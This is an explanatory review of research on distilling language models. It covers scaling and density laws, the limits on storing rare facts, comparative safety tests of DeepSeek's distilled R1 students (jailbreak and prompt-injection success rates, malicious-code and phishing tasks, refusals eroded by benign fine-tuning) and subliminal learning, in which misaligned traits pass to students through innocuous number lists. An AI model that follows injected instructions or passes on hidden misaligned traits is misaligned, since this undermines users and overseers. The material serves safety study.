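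A developer who would have to train a teacher for a single student should skip distillation, because in the fitted law, spending the whole budget on ordinary training always gave a lower loss. Distillation makes sense when the teacher already exists or has other uses, as Llama 3.1 and R1 did, and when the student's training budget is below a threshold that rises with the student's size. Above that threshold, ordinary training matches it. Distillation therefore brings a small model closer to the best loss its size allows, using less text, but does not improve that best loss. The law covers only loss on web text during pretraining. It does not predict how much a model can gain at mathematics from fine-tuning on a few billion tokens of worked solutions, which is how DeepSeek made its students.

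### The densing law

Small models have improved quickly even without teachers, and density is a common measure of this improvement. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's density as its effective size divided by its actual size. The effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same benchmark scores, so a 4B model that performs like a 12B reference model has a density of 3.

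Xiao and colleagues computed the effective size in two steps. They first trained reference models of 5 million to 800 million parameters and fitted a curve for how loss on benchmark answers falls with size and data. These models were too small to do much better than guessing on the benchmarks, so the team used larger models from the MiniCPM-3 family to fit a second curve, from loss to score. To find a model's effective size, they used the second curve to convert its score to a loss, and the first to convert that loss to a size.

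They applied this to 29 open base models and five benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), BBH (logic puzzles), MATH, and two sets of programming tasks. Meta's first Llama model, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1. Gemma 2 9B and MiniCPM-3-4B reached about 3. The team then fitted a line through the densest models of each period:

ln(ρ_max) = A·t + B

Here ρ_max is the highest density so far and t is time in days. A came out at about 0.0073, so density doubles every ln 2/0.0073, or 95 days. Rounding A to 0.007 gives the 3.3 months in the paper's headline claim. The journal version appeared in November 2025 and covered 51 models released up to April 2025. It gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, the size needed for a given score falls tenfold in about a year.

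The trend is probably real for these benchmarks, but density depends on more than how efficiently a model uses its parameters. The calculation assumes that the reference model trained on one trillion tokens. Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion, so part of its density comes from training on more text, and Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the growth in density to larger and better training sets. They also warn that some developers put fine-tuning data into pretraining, which can leak test questions and inflate scores. The trend line describes only the densest models, and the fit leaves out chat and reasoning models, including all six R1 students.

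### Facts that do not compress

A small model can learn a method for solving equations and apply it to any number of problems, but it has to store the founding year of each university separately. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, used this difference to test whether the densing law also holds for facts. A founding year between 1500 and 2025 takes about nine bits to specify, and earlier experiments suggest that a model can store about two to four bits of fact per parameter. A model cannot exceed that limit through better training. It mostly learns the facts that appear often in its training text, and a larger model learns more of the rare ones.

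Li wrote 1,400 questions, starting with easy ones about capital cities and ending with the research field of little-cited computer scientists. One question of middling difficulty asks when National Pingtung University of Education was founded (1940). After removing 89 ambiguous questions, Li fitted

accuracy = slope · log₁₀(N) + constant

to 93 open models between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. The slope was 0.159, so a tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points, and size explained 91% of the variation in accuracy (an R² of 0.910).

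To look for improvement over time, Li used 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, for which the slope of accuracy against log₁₀ size was 0.149 (R² = 0.815). If density doubled every 3.5 months for facts as well, accuracy at a fixed size should rise by 0.149 × log₁₀(2)/3.5, or about 1.3 points a month. The measured rise was 0.13 points a month (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33), not significantly different from zero. The top of that interval is about 4 points a year, equivalent to effective size doubling every fourteen months. The data rule out the densing rate for these facts but not a slow improvement.

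Li ran the same kind of regression on scores that developers had published for standard benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Models | R² with log size | Points gained per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 0.52 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 25 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
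| Li's questions | 93 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

Scores on benchmarks that need more reasoning depend less on model size and rise faster when size is fixed. GPQA also requires scientific knowledge, but much of it is textbook material that even a small model may have seen many times. So the facts that stay tied to size are mainly rare ones. The SimpleQA result rests on only ten models, but it supports Li's finding with questions that Li did not choose.

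That independent support matters because Li's method favors questions that larger models answer better. Li sorted the questions by testing six models of increasing size, and dropped any that a larger model got wrong after a smaller one had got it right. This makes the fit between score and size look tighter than it would on a random set of obscure facts. Benjamin Sturgeon and Lawrence Chan reported further problems with the first version of the paper in a post titled *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*. About a quarter of the questions about researchers could refer to more than one person. Li's code also raised negative scores to zero, although the paper claimed otherwise, and this inflated the scores of small models.

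The problems badly affect Li's size estimates for closed models. Li first put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturgeon and Chan's corrections gave about 1.5 trillion, and Li's revised paper gives 4.7 trillion, with a range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. But the finding about time held up. The monthly change stayed close to zero each time Sturgeon and Chan refitted the regression, whether with separate terms for each developer and model family, without reasoning variants, without the models used to sort the questions, or with either way of scoring. They also disagree with Li's claim to have falsified the densing law, and they are right, since Xiao and colleagues did not design it to cover recall of facts. The two results are compatible because they measure different abilities.

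Li's data also help with two problems in plotting models by size. The first is whether to use total or active parameters for mixture-of-experts models. Total parameters predict factual accuracy better (R² of 0.67 against 0.41), so a plot of stored knowledge should place Qwen3-30B-A3B at 30B, not 3B. The second is that a model's tendency to refuse can distort measurements of its capability. The estimated size of Anthropic's Claude Opus fell from about 892 billion parameters for version 4.5 to 236 billion for version 4.8, which Li attributes to the later model declining to answer more often.

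A model's size only roughly determines how many facts it can recall. When Li predicted each open model's size from its factual recall, using data from the other 92 models, the typical error was a factor of about 1.5. However, Llama 3.1 70B answered like a model 3.5 to 4.2 times its size, and several small Qwen models answered like models well under half their size. Training affects how many facts a model of a given size learns, but this number has not risen steadily from one generation to the next.

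### Why distillation helps reasoning more than recall

He and colleagues found the same division between reasoning and factual recall inside a single model. They ran two experiments on open checkpoints from the OLMo-2 family, using the same mixture of texts in both. In one, a 1B-parameter student started from random weights and trained on 100 billion tokens. Moderate distillation improved both its reasoning and its recall of facts. In the other, the student had already trained on 4 trillion tokens and continued for 60 billion more. Distillation again improved reasoning, but the student recalled slightly fewer facts than one trained without distillation.

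The table gives average scores for the second experiment with a 7B teacher. The reasoning score covers six tests and the recall score covers three sets of factual questions.

| Training method | Reasoning after mid-training | Recall after mid-training | Reasoning after post-training | Recall after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary next-token training | 26.1 | 30.3 | 38.5 | 27.5 |
| Logit distillation | 36.1 | 29.0 | 45.7 | 27.4 |
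| Switch Distillation | 44.7 | 29.3 | 50.6 | 28.2 |

The loss of recall is small, about one point, and it disappears after post-training, partly because the ordinary model loses more recall at that stage. Logit distillation raised the reasoning score by ten points in mid-training but did not improve recall.

He and colleagues traced this to the teacher's confidence. The teacher is usually confident about the next token in a worked math problem and much less confident in general text, where the next token may be a name or a date. A student also learns a fact earlier when the teacher is confident about it. By the end of pretraining, the student had learned 67% of the fifth of facts the teacher was most confident about, and only 5% of the fifth it was least confident about. The facts left to learn in mid-training are therefore mostly ones the teacher is unsure of and teaches poorly.

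Mixing distillation into ordinary training weakens the student's push toward a fact the teacher is unsure of. Suppose a passage gives a founding year, and the student gives that year almost no probability while the teacher gives it 0.04. Ordinary training has a target of 1 for that year. An equal mix of ordinary training and distillation has a target of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.04, or 0.52, so the student gets about half the push toward the right year. He and colleagues measured a drop to about half for the facts the teacher was least sure of.

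Their remedy, Switch Distillation, uses the teacher only for the 20% of tokens where it is most confident and trains on the real text everywhere else. It gave the highest reasoning scores in the table and lost less recall than ordinary distillation. But recall still ended within one point of the model that had no teacher, as Li's results would predict for a model that stayed at 1B.

"Capability" therefore covers both reasoning and knowledge of rare facts, which respond differently to training. Developers can improve a model's reasoning without adding parameters, by using a teacher or better data, but they mostly cannot do the same for rare facts, which take up space in the weights. Letting a model reason at length before it answers does not remove this limit. Across 30 pairs of models with and without a reasoning mode, Li found that reasoning raised factual accuracy by only 2.3 points on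 average, and the benefit disappeared on the most obscure questions.

Some facts pass from teacher to student, including false ones. Li compared the wrong answers that pairs of models gave to obscure questions. Models from different developers almost never gave the same wrong answer, but Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 shared 36% to 50% of its errors with GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and models from Mistral and Alibaba. Li takes this as a sign that Baidu trained it on text from several of them. Such comparisons often involve few shared errors, so this evidence about ERNIE's lineage is suggestive but not conclusive.

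### How much of the gain comes from distillation

Distillation seems to account for a minority of the growth in density. Between the first Llama and Gemma 2 9B, density rose at least thirtyfold. The gain of two and a half times from distillation in Google's small-scale Gemma 2 tests is about a quarter of that on a logarithmic scale. The comparison is rough, since Google used very small models and measured perplexity rather than benchmark scores, but it fits with Xiao and colleagues' view that more and better data caused most of the growth. The Tsinghua announcement also lists better architectures and training algorithms as causes, but gives no estimate of how much each contributed.

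Xiao and colleagues go further and argue that distillation usually fails to raise density. They compared five models (Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and another pruned Llama model) with the larger models they took to be the sources, and only Gemma 2 9B was denser than its source. They suspect that developers did not train the small models for long enough. But this comparison cannot show whether distillation helped. That would require comparing each distilled model with one of the same size trained without a teacher. A distilled 3B model may be less dense than its 8B source and still be much better than a 3B model trained without a teacher.

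The case for distillation is stronger for reasoning. DeepSeek's two 32B models started from the same base checkpoint, and the one trained on a teacher's solutions scored 72.6 on AIME 2024, against 47.0 for the one trained with reinforcement learning alone. The effect of distillation is hard to separate from that of better data, however, because the teacher's main contribution in response distillation is the data. A small model can also keep improving after distillation. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, one of the later models covered in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, is DeepSeek's distilled 7B model with further reinforcement learning. It scored 69.8 on AIME 2024, about the same as DeepSeek's distilled 14B model.

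## Are released distilled models less safe than the models they came from?

*DeepSeek-R1* gives the distilled models' scores on five benchmarks, all in mathematics, science or programming. DeepSeek rates R1 itself as moderately safe, about level with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, but it did not test the safety of the distilled models. The evidence about their safety therefore comes from other groups.

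Three studies compared the students with chat models of the same size, and each concluded that distillation makes a model less safe in at least some respects. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the 70B student alongside Llama 3.3 70B, R1 and DeepSeek-V3. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), by a team at the telecommunications company China Unicom, tested all six students in Chinese. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) tested the four smallest on safety, toxicity, stereotyping, ethics, privacy and questions about recent events.

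All three studies use DeepSeek's distilled models. Google and Meta have not released undistilled versions of the small Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 models, so outside researchers cannot run the same comparison on them.

### What a gap between two models can show

Suppose a base checkpoint refuses a share B of harmful requests. The developer's chat tuning changes that share by C, so the instruct sibling refuses B + C. DeepSeek's fine-tuning of the same base checkpoint changes it by D, so the student refuses B + D. The gap between the student and its sibling is then

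(B + D) − (B + C) = D − C

As a hypothetical example, the base checkpoint might refuse 10 requests in 100, its chat-tuned sibling 95, and the distilled student 40. Distillation would then have raised refusals by 30, even though the student refuses 55 fewer requests than its sibling. The gap between the student and its sibling shows only that DeepSeek's training increased refusals less than the developer's chat tuning did.

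The 70B student started at B + C, so the gap between it and Llama 3.3 70B Instruct is the effect of DeepSeek's fine-tuning. The table lists what each comparison in the three studies can measure.

| Student | Compared with | What the gap measures |
|---|---|---|
| 70B | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, its starting checkpoint | The change during distillation |
| 8B, 14B and 32B | The instruct sibling | DeepSeek's fine-tuning against the developer's chat tuning of the same base checkpoint |
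| 1.5B and 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct of the same size, the instruct sibling | The same as for the 8B, 14B and 32B students |
| 1.5B and 7B | Qwen2.5-Instruct of the same size, a general chat model | The same, plus the effect of the mathematics training behind the student's starting checkpoint |
| 70B | The finished R1 | The distance from a later version of the student's teacher |

Zhang and colleagues call their comparison models the "base models" from which DeepSeek derived the students. Kini and colleagues say they study the conversion of chat models into reasoning models. Both descriptions fit only one of the six students, the 70B model, which Kini and colleagues left out because they lacked the computing power. None of the three teams published safety scores for the base checkpoints of the other five students, so nobody can calculate D for those five from these data.

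Comparing a student with its sibling still helps a developer choosing between two 8B models, because the developer cares how each one behaves, not how it got that way.

### The 70B student and its starting checkpoint

Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was safe. Four of their tests put harmful tasks to the model directly:

- AIR-Bench has 5,694 prompts based on government regulations and company policies.
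- The MITRE test has 377 requests for help with cyberattacks, one for each technique in a standard catalog.
- The code-interpreter test has 500 tasks that ask a model to write or run malicious code.
- The phishing test has 200 conversations in which the model must trick another model into giving up information or running malware.

They also ran 810 jailbreaks and 251 prompt injections, which are instructions planted in the input to override the model's task. The table gives the results in percent. Higher is safer in the first four rows and lower is safer in the last two.

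| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | 70B student | R1 | V3 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench, safe answers | 52.9 | 46.0 | 51.6 | 38.8 | 70.1 |
| Code interpreter, safe answers | 70.4 | 43.2 | 49.6 | 82.2 | 95.4 |
| MITRE, safe answers | 27.1 | 22.3 | 7.4 | 14.6 | 80.9 |
| Phishing, conversations without an attack | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 95.0 |
| Jailbreaks that succeeded | 82.1 | 74.6 | 73.9 | 84.6 | 56.6 |
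| Prompt injections that succeeded | 25.1 | 39.0 | 40.2 | 34.3 | 15.5 |

The student did worse than Llama 3.3 on all four direct tests. The drops of 6.9 points on AIR-Bench and 27.2 points on the code test are too large to be chance. The MITRE drop, about 18 of 377 requests, could be chance. On the phishing test, Llama 3.3 held back in only 8 of 200 conversations, so the student had little room to do worse. On AIR-Bench, the student was more than 20 points worse in some categories, such as security risks, but 11 points better on hate and toxicity.

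In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the jailbreak success rate over 810 prompts was 7.5 points lower for the student than for Llama 3.3. This contradicts their claim that distillation harmed safety "consistently in all the safety tests".

Zhou and colleagues observed a difference in how the models refuse that may explain the mixed result. A chat model usually refuses at once, while an R1-style model reasons first and refuses only if it concludes that the request is unsafe. Reasoning first could help against a jailbreak that hides the harm in a story or a role, but it could make the model less safe on a plain request that Llama 3.3 would have refused in its first few words. They saw the reasoning fail in three ways: the model noticed the danger but helped anyway, the jailbreak persuaded it that the request was acceptable, or it never considered safety.

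The figures in the table cover only final answers, and the student's reasoning was less safe than its answers. On AIR-Bench, 40.4% of its reasoning texts were safe, compared with 46.0% of its answers. On the jailbreak set, 15.3% of its reasoning texts and 28.7% of its answers were safe. In some cases the student worked out how to carry out an attack and then declined to help, so anyone who read the reasoning could still see the method.

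The student's unsafe answers were more useful than Llama 3.3's. Zhou and colleagues took the AIR-Bench questions that both models had answered unsafely and scored the answers with two reward models, which rated the student's as more helpful. The student's average skill at phishing was also higher, at 1.96 on a scale of 0 to 5, compared with 1.61 for Llama 3.3. The capability gains from distillation can therefore affect safety even if the model refuses as often as before.

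Zhang and colleagues tested the same two models in Chinese and got a more favorable result for the student. The student was worse than Llama 3.3 at spotting risky content in multiple-choice questions (82.58% correct against 87.43%). But when asked risky questions directly, it refused slightly more often (55.08% against 52.48%) and gave harmful answers half as often (3.46% against 6.91%). These percentages imply 463 direct questions, so the student gave 16 harmful answers and Llama 3.3 gave 32.

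Zhang and colleagues suggest that Llama 3.3 had seen little Chinese text in pretraining and that distillation taught it to understand and refuse Chinese questions. If they are right, the improvement comes as much from better Chinese as from a stronger tendency to refuse, and it doesn't conflict with the losses in English. Together the two studies give fairly good evidence that distillation made this student less safe on plain English requests, especially in tasks that involve running code. But they cover only this student, the only one DeepSeek made from a chat model.

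### R1, V3 and the student

On AIR-Bench and the code test, the 70B student scored lower on safety than both R1 and Llama 3.3, the checkpoint it started from. On MITRE, it scored between the two.

The finished R1 is not quite the right model to compare its distilled students with, because an earlier checkpoint wrote their reasoning samples before DeepSeek added R1's safety training. A student without that training could easily be less safe than the finished R1, even if it imitated its real teacher perfectly. DeepSeek has not released the earlier checkpoint, so outside researchers cannot test it.

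The student's figures for jailbreaks and prompt injections, which manipulate the model's instructions, are each within about a point of R1's and 8 to 14 points from Llama 3.3's. The change is clearest for direct injections, where the attacker writes the overriding instruction into the user's message. These succeeded 15.8% of the time on Llama 3.3, 33.7% on the student and 34.7% on R1. Indirect injections, which are placed in material such as a web page, succeeded 58.2% of the time on both Llama 3.3 and the student. The student may have learned from R1 to follow whatever instruction it has just read, but results from one student are not enough to establish that.

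V3, the students' other teacher, was trained from the same pretrained model as R1, so comparing the two gives some idea of how reasoning training affects safety. In Zhou and colleagues' results, R1 was safer than V3 on AIR-Bench by 12.8 points and on jailbreaks by 10.6, but less safe on the code test by 32.6 points, on MITRE by 7.2 and on prompt injection by 6.0. R1 could therefore rank above V3 in a study that uses general questions about policy violations and below it in a study of cybersecurity.

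Ratings of R1 on its own vary just as much. Zhang and colleagues describe a test in which researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania gave 50 harmful prompts to R1 and got a harmful answer every time. That result is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's "moderate" rating.

OpenAI's o3-mini is also a reasoning model, and it was the safest of the five models in every row of the table. Reasoning before answering therefore doesn't have to make a model unsafe. OpenAI has not published the full details of o3-mini's safety measures, so we can't tell from this comparison which of them made it safer than the other models.

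### The students that started from base checkpoints

Zhang and colleagues used a two-part benchmark. The multiple-choice questions test whether a model can identify risky content in five areas, including discrimination, violation of values and infringement of rights. The open questions are requests that a model should refuse. The team counted how often each model refused, answered responsibly (which includes offering positive guidance) or answered harmfully. Each cell in the table gives the chat model's result first, then the student's.

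| Student | Correct on multiple choice (%) | Responsible answers (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 51.50 / 54.44 | 49.24 / 47.08 | 15.77 / 7.13 |
| 7B | 70.01 / 66.50 | 62.20 / 49.03 | 7.13 / 3.02 |
| 8B | 69.18 / 76.45 | 44.71 / 50.76 | 3.67 / 3.02 |
| 14B | 91.64 / 81.88 | 63.71 / 50.54 | 0.00 / 1.30 |
| 32B | 87.68 / 82.13 | 63.28 / 52.70 | 0.00 / 0.86 |
| 70B | 87.43 / 82.58 | 50.32 / 53.78 | 6.91 / 3.46 |
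| Mean, as published | 76.17 / 74.00 | 55.58 / 50.65 | 5.58 / 3.13 |

Four of the six students were less accurate than their chat models, while the 1.5B and 8B students were more accurate. Mean accuracy fell by about two points. (The six printed chat-model scores average 76.24 rather than 76.17, a negligible difference.) The mean rate of harmful answers fell by almost half. The students are therefore slightly less safe than the chat models by accuracy, but clearly safer by their rate of harmful answers.

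The two measures give different results because they test different things. Accuracy partly measures capability, since a model has to understand the Chinese text and know the rules to pick the risky option from a list. The harm rate is based on what a model writes in response to risky requests, so a model that can't name the kind of discrimination in a passage may still write nothing offensive.

A response that isn't a refusal isn't necessarily harmful. On average, the students refused 59.36% of the open questions and answered 3.13% harmfully, so if no response counted as both, more than a third were neither refusals nor harmful. The chat models refused slightly more often (60.65%) and answered responsibly five percentage points more often. The students therefore gave more answers that were harmless but not especially responsible, and whether that makes them less safe depends on what a developer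 wants from them.

More than half of the fall in the mean comes from the 1.5B pair, whose chat model gave the largest number of harmful answers. The 14B and 32B chat models gave none, but their students gave six and four, respectively.

The six students' rates of responsible answers all fall between 47% and 54%, while the chat models' rates range from 45% to 64%. This would make sense if the students picked up similar habits from training on the same 800,000 samples, while the chat models still reflected the choices of the companies that tuned them. Whether a student scored above or below its chat model, and by how much, would then depend largely on the chat model's score. With only six pairs, this pattern is suggestive but not conclusive.

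Discrimination is the exception. All six students answered these questions less accurately than their chat models, by 2 to 25 points, and refused discriminatory requests less often. The 7B student got 36.09% of the questions right, while its chat model got 61.52%. Distillation made the 70B model worse in this area. For the other five, the gap means that Alibaba's and Meta's chat tuning covered discrimination better than DeepSeek's data did.

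### Refusal, toxicity and privacy in English

Kini and colleagues compared three ways of making a reasoning model: fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, reinforcement learning, and distillation. Their distilled models are DeepSeek's 1.5B, 7B, 8B and 14B students. The table gives the published average percentages for these students and for the chat models.

| Measure | Chat models | Distilled students | Safer direction |
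|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests handled safely | 80 | 20 | Higher |
| Ordinary ethics questions refused | 0.52 | 32.00 | Lower |
| Stereotyped answers, neutral prompt | 4.91 | 10.50 | Lower |
| Average toxicity score, neutral prompt | 17.72 | 20.28 | Lower |
| Refused questions about events after training | 24.52 | 8.15 | Higher |
| Private data leaked, no examples given | 86.30 | 81.47 | Lower |
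| Private data leaked after three examples of refusing | 22.36 | 5.12 | Lower |
| Private data leaked after three examples of leaking | 96.53 | 49.70 | Lower |

The students did worst on harmful requests, such as a question about hiding malware inside an ordinary file. They handled a fifth of these requests safely, while the chat models handled four fifths. The students and the chat models were built separately from the same parent models, so this gap doesn't show that distillation removed any safe behavior.

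This gap is also far larger than the one in Chinese, where Zhang and colleagues found an average refusal rate of about 60% for the same four students, only two percentage points below their siblings' rate. The two studies used different languages and questions, and different chat models for the 1.5B and 7B students. DeepSeek's data may have taught the students to decline questions about discrimination or politics but not requests for criminal help. That would fit the results, but neither study tested it.

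The students did better than the chat models on privacy, though still poorly. The researchers gave each model a text containing personal details, such as email addresses and card numbers, and then asked for one of them. After three examples in which an assistant handed over such data, the chat models leaked it 96.53% of the time and the students 49.70%. The students also leaked less than the chat models after examples of refusing. Without any examples, both groups leaked more than 80% of the time.

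The students also refused 32% of simple ethics questions, which asked whether an action was "wrong" or "not wrong", while the chat models refused almost none. Some of these refusals may be failures to answer in the required form rather than excessive caution. One of the fine-tuned reasoning models, s1.1-1.5B, refused every such question when it saw no examples but almost none after five, a change that caution would not easily explain. Accuracy seems to count only the questions a model answered, because the researchers give no accuracy figure for a model that refused everything. If so, the students answered about 36% of all the ethics questions correctly, compared with about 53% for the four chat models of the same sizes.

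Some of the published averages exaggerate the effect of distillation because the chat models and distilled models being compared do not match. The chat-model average for toxicity includes a 4B Qwen3 model that has no distilled counterpart in the study. Without it, the other four chat models average 20.01, practically the same as the distilled models' 20.28. Accuracy on ordinary ethics questions falls from 59.14% to 52.49% in the published averages, but most of that drop disappears when only the four matching chat models are counted, since they average 53.38%. The gaps in refusals of ethics questions and in stereotyping remain, although the 1.5B distilled model accounts for nearly all of the stereotyping on neutral prompts.

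The individual toxicity scores repeat the pattern from the Chinese tests.

| Student | Toxicity of chat model | Toxicity of student |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 11.93 | 23.29 |
| 7B | 32.59 | 15.72 |
| 8B | 8.14 | 19.65 |
| 14B | 27.39 | 22.44 |

The distilled models' toxicity scores are within eight points of one another, while the chat models' scores span 24. Distillation seems to make the 1.5B and 8B models more toxic and the 7B and 14B models less toxic, but much of the difference comes from variation among the chat models. A system prompt ordering the models to be offensive had a larger effect. It raised the 8B distilled model's score to 50.06, while the 8B chat model's score stayed at 8.08, so Meta's tuning had taught its model to resist such orders and DeepSeek's had not.

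Kini and colleagues conclude that distillation preserves good behavior better than fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on some measures. On toxicity, their fine-tuned models averaged 41.93 and their reinforcement-learning models 31.37. But the three groups overlap, so the study can't separate the effect of a training method from the effect of a model's lineage. DeepSeek distilled its students by fine-tuning them on written-out reasoning. The reinforcement-learning group includes Qwen3-4B, which the Qwen team distilled from a larger Qwen3 model, and DeepScaleR-1.5B, whose developers applied reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's 1.5B student. That shared origin would explain why DeepScaleR and the student have almost the same toxicity scores, 23.59 and 23.29.

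The same problem affects their proposed explanation, that a model behaves worse the further it drifts from its chat version. They measured the KL divergence between pairs of 1.5B models and, on toxicity prompts, found 357 for the distilled student against 23 for ordinary chat tuning. But the student didn't start from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, so it can't have drifted from it. KL divergence here measures how differently two related models write, and a model that reasons at length will write very differently from one that doesn't.

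### How harmless training data can weaken refusals

The 70B student started with safety training, and DeepSeek documented no attempt to remove it. The fine-tuning data was mostly mathematics and code. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning damaged the model's safety by accident. They cite a 2023 paper by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning a chat model can unintentionally make it less safe, even without a teacher model or harmful examples in the training data.

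A simple model shows how it can happen. Suppose a chat model's chance of refusing a request depends on an internal score s:

probability of refusal = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

Suppose harmful requests give a score s of 3, so the model refuses 95% of them. A developer then fine-tunes it on mathematics, using data that contains no harmful requests, so the training loss never penalizes a change in how the model would respond to one. But the same weights produce both the mathematics and the refusals, so changing them to improve the mathematics can also shift s. If s falls by 2, the model refuses 73% of harmful requests. If it falls by 4, the model refuses 27%. A base checkpoint whose score starts at −2 refuses only 12%, so its refusal rate can fall by at most 12 percentage points.

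R1-style training could be especially damaging to a student's safety training. Qi and colleagues later argued that safety training works mainly on the first few tokens of an answer. A chat model that starts with an apology, for example, will usually go on to refuse. Reasoning samples teach a student to start every answer by thinking through the problem. After hundreds of thousands of examples, it may do the same with a harmful request and begin working out how to help before it reaches a point where it could refuse. This fits Zhou and colleagues' observation that R1-style models refuse only when their reasoning leads them to. DeepSeek also used a lower learning rate for the 70B student than for any other, so the same starting model trained at a higher rate might have lost more of its safety training.

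The comparison with Llama 3.3 can't separate this side effect from the teacher's influence. Separating them would require a control model, made by fine-tuning Llama 3.3 on an equal amount of mathematics and code written by people or by a teacher known to be very safe. If the control lost as much safety as DeepSeek's student, the cause would be fine-tuning in general. None of the three teams trained such a control.

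More fine-tuning can also raise a student's safety scores. Zhang and colleagues retrained the six students on about 50,000 samples, which mixed safety instructions with examples of reasoning so that the models would not forget how to solve problems. Average accuracy on the multiple-choice questions rose from 74.00% to 83.12%, refusals from 59.36% to 66.92%, and responsible answers from 50.65% to 65.88%. Harmful answers fell from 3.13% to 1.55%. The retrained students were safer than the chat models on all four measures, though their sizes had not changed. Their reasoning declined only slightly. No student lost more than 3.1 points on MATH-500, and coding scores fell by 0.3 to 4.1 points. The safety instructions covered some of the same areas as the benchmark, including discrimination, so the improvement on other kinds of harmful request may be smaller.

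## Does a teacher's disposition reach its student through harmless training data?

The comparisons between DeepSeek's students and other chat models could not separate the teacher's influence from the side effects of fine-tuning. Controlled experiments separate the two by varying only the teacher's disposition. Researchers give copies of one model different dispositions, have each copy write harmless text, and train an identical student on each copy's text. If the students behave differently, the teacher's disposition is the likely cause.

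Students trained on harmless text from teachers with different dispositions often behave differently, even when the text is only numbers or correct answers to science questions. The difference between the students ranges from zero to almost the full difference between their teachers.

### Subliminal learning

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect, which they called subliminal learning, in a 2025 preprint and then in *Nature* in April 2026. Their basic experiment has four steps.

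1. A system prompt, which is a standing instruction to a model, tells the teacher that it loves owls.
2. The teacher continues lists of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982".
3. A filter removes any list that hints at owls or breaks the required format.
4. The student, a copy of the same model without the system prompt, trains on the lists that remain.

Cloud and colleagues found that a student model trained on numbers generated by a teacher that favors owls names owls as its favorite animal more often than it did before. They found the same kind of transfer from misaligned teachers, which give harmful or hostile answers, and when the training data was computer code or written-out reasoning instead of numbers. The transfer was reliable only when the teacher and student shared a starting model.

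A September 2026 reproduction supports the claim but shows that it doesn't hold in every case. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, had each teacher write 30,000 lists of numbers and kept 10,000 after filtering. They also trained a control student on lists the same model wrote without the special prompt, since training on numbers might by itself change a model's answers. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 8B with preferences for animals, actors and politicians.

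One of the largest effects appeared when the teacher's prompt expressed a love of Donald Trump. The Qwen student named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control student. Yet a simple classifier trained to tell a teacher's lists from the control lists scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. The effect on students was smaller in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. Even in Qwen, students trained on lists from teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did.

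The training also reduced the share of Qwen's answers that simply named an animal, as asked, from about 99% to about 50%. Most of the other answers missed the required format, sometimes because the model spoke as if it were the animal or said it loved the animal.

Two variations tested what kind of data carries the trait. Chess moves transmitted preferences less well than numbers did, and lists of one-digit numbers transmitted them better than three-digit ones. The researchers had expected three-digit numbers to work better because they leave more room for a hidden signal. They suggest that a small vocabulary concentrates the signal in fewer tokens.

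In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran the number experiment on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with both animal-loving and misaligned teachers. The table gives the percentage of answers that show the trait, averaged over repeated runs.

| Trait of the teacher | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loves owls | 1.1 | 30.7 | 1.0 | 17.8 |
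| Loves cats | 1.7 | 6.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Loves dogs | 10.3 | 28.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Loves tigers | 7.9 | 16.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Loves whales | 0.6 | 48.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Gives misaligned answers | 0.0 | 29.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

The misalignment result for Qwen is the most worrying, since nearly a third of the student's answers were misaligned after it trained on only numbers. This result was also fairly stable between runs, whereas the animal results varied so much that the standard deviation for tigers is larger than the average. In Llama, only the owl preference passed to the student, and not in every run.

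Most of these experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a low-compute form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to this method in its title. If that is right, developers who update all of a student's weights face less risk from number sequences.

### Why a shared starting model matters

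Cloud and colleagues explain the effect with an argument about weights. Suppose a teacher and a student start with the same weights, and a little training changes the teacher's by a small amount v. Take any prompt, and let J describe how the model's output on that prompt responds to a small change in each weight. The teacher's output now differs from the student's by Jv. If the error is the squared difference between the two outputs, one small training step toward the teacher changes the student's weights by

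Δ = η · JᵀJv

where η is the learning rate. To see whether the student has moved in the same direction as the teacher, multiply the two changes together:

v · Δ = η · |Jv|²

Because a square can't be negative, the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompt was about. If v was a training step toward a preference for owls, the student's step either strengthens that preference or leaves it unchanged.

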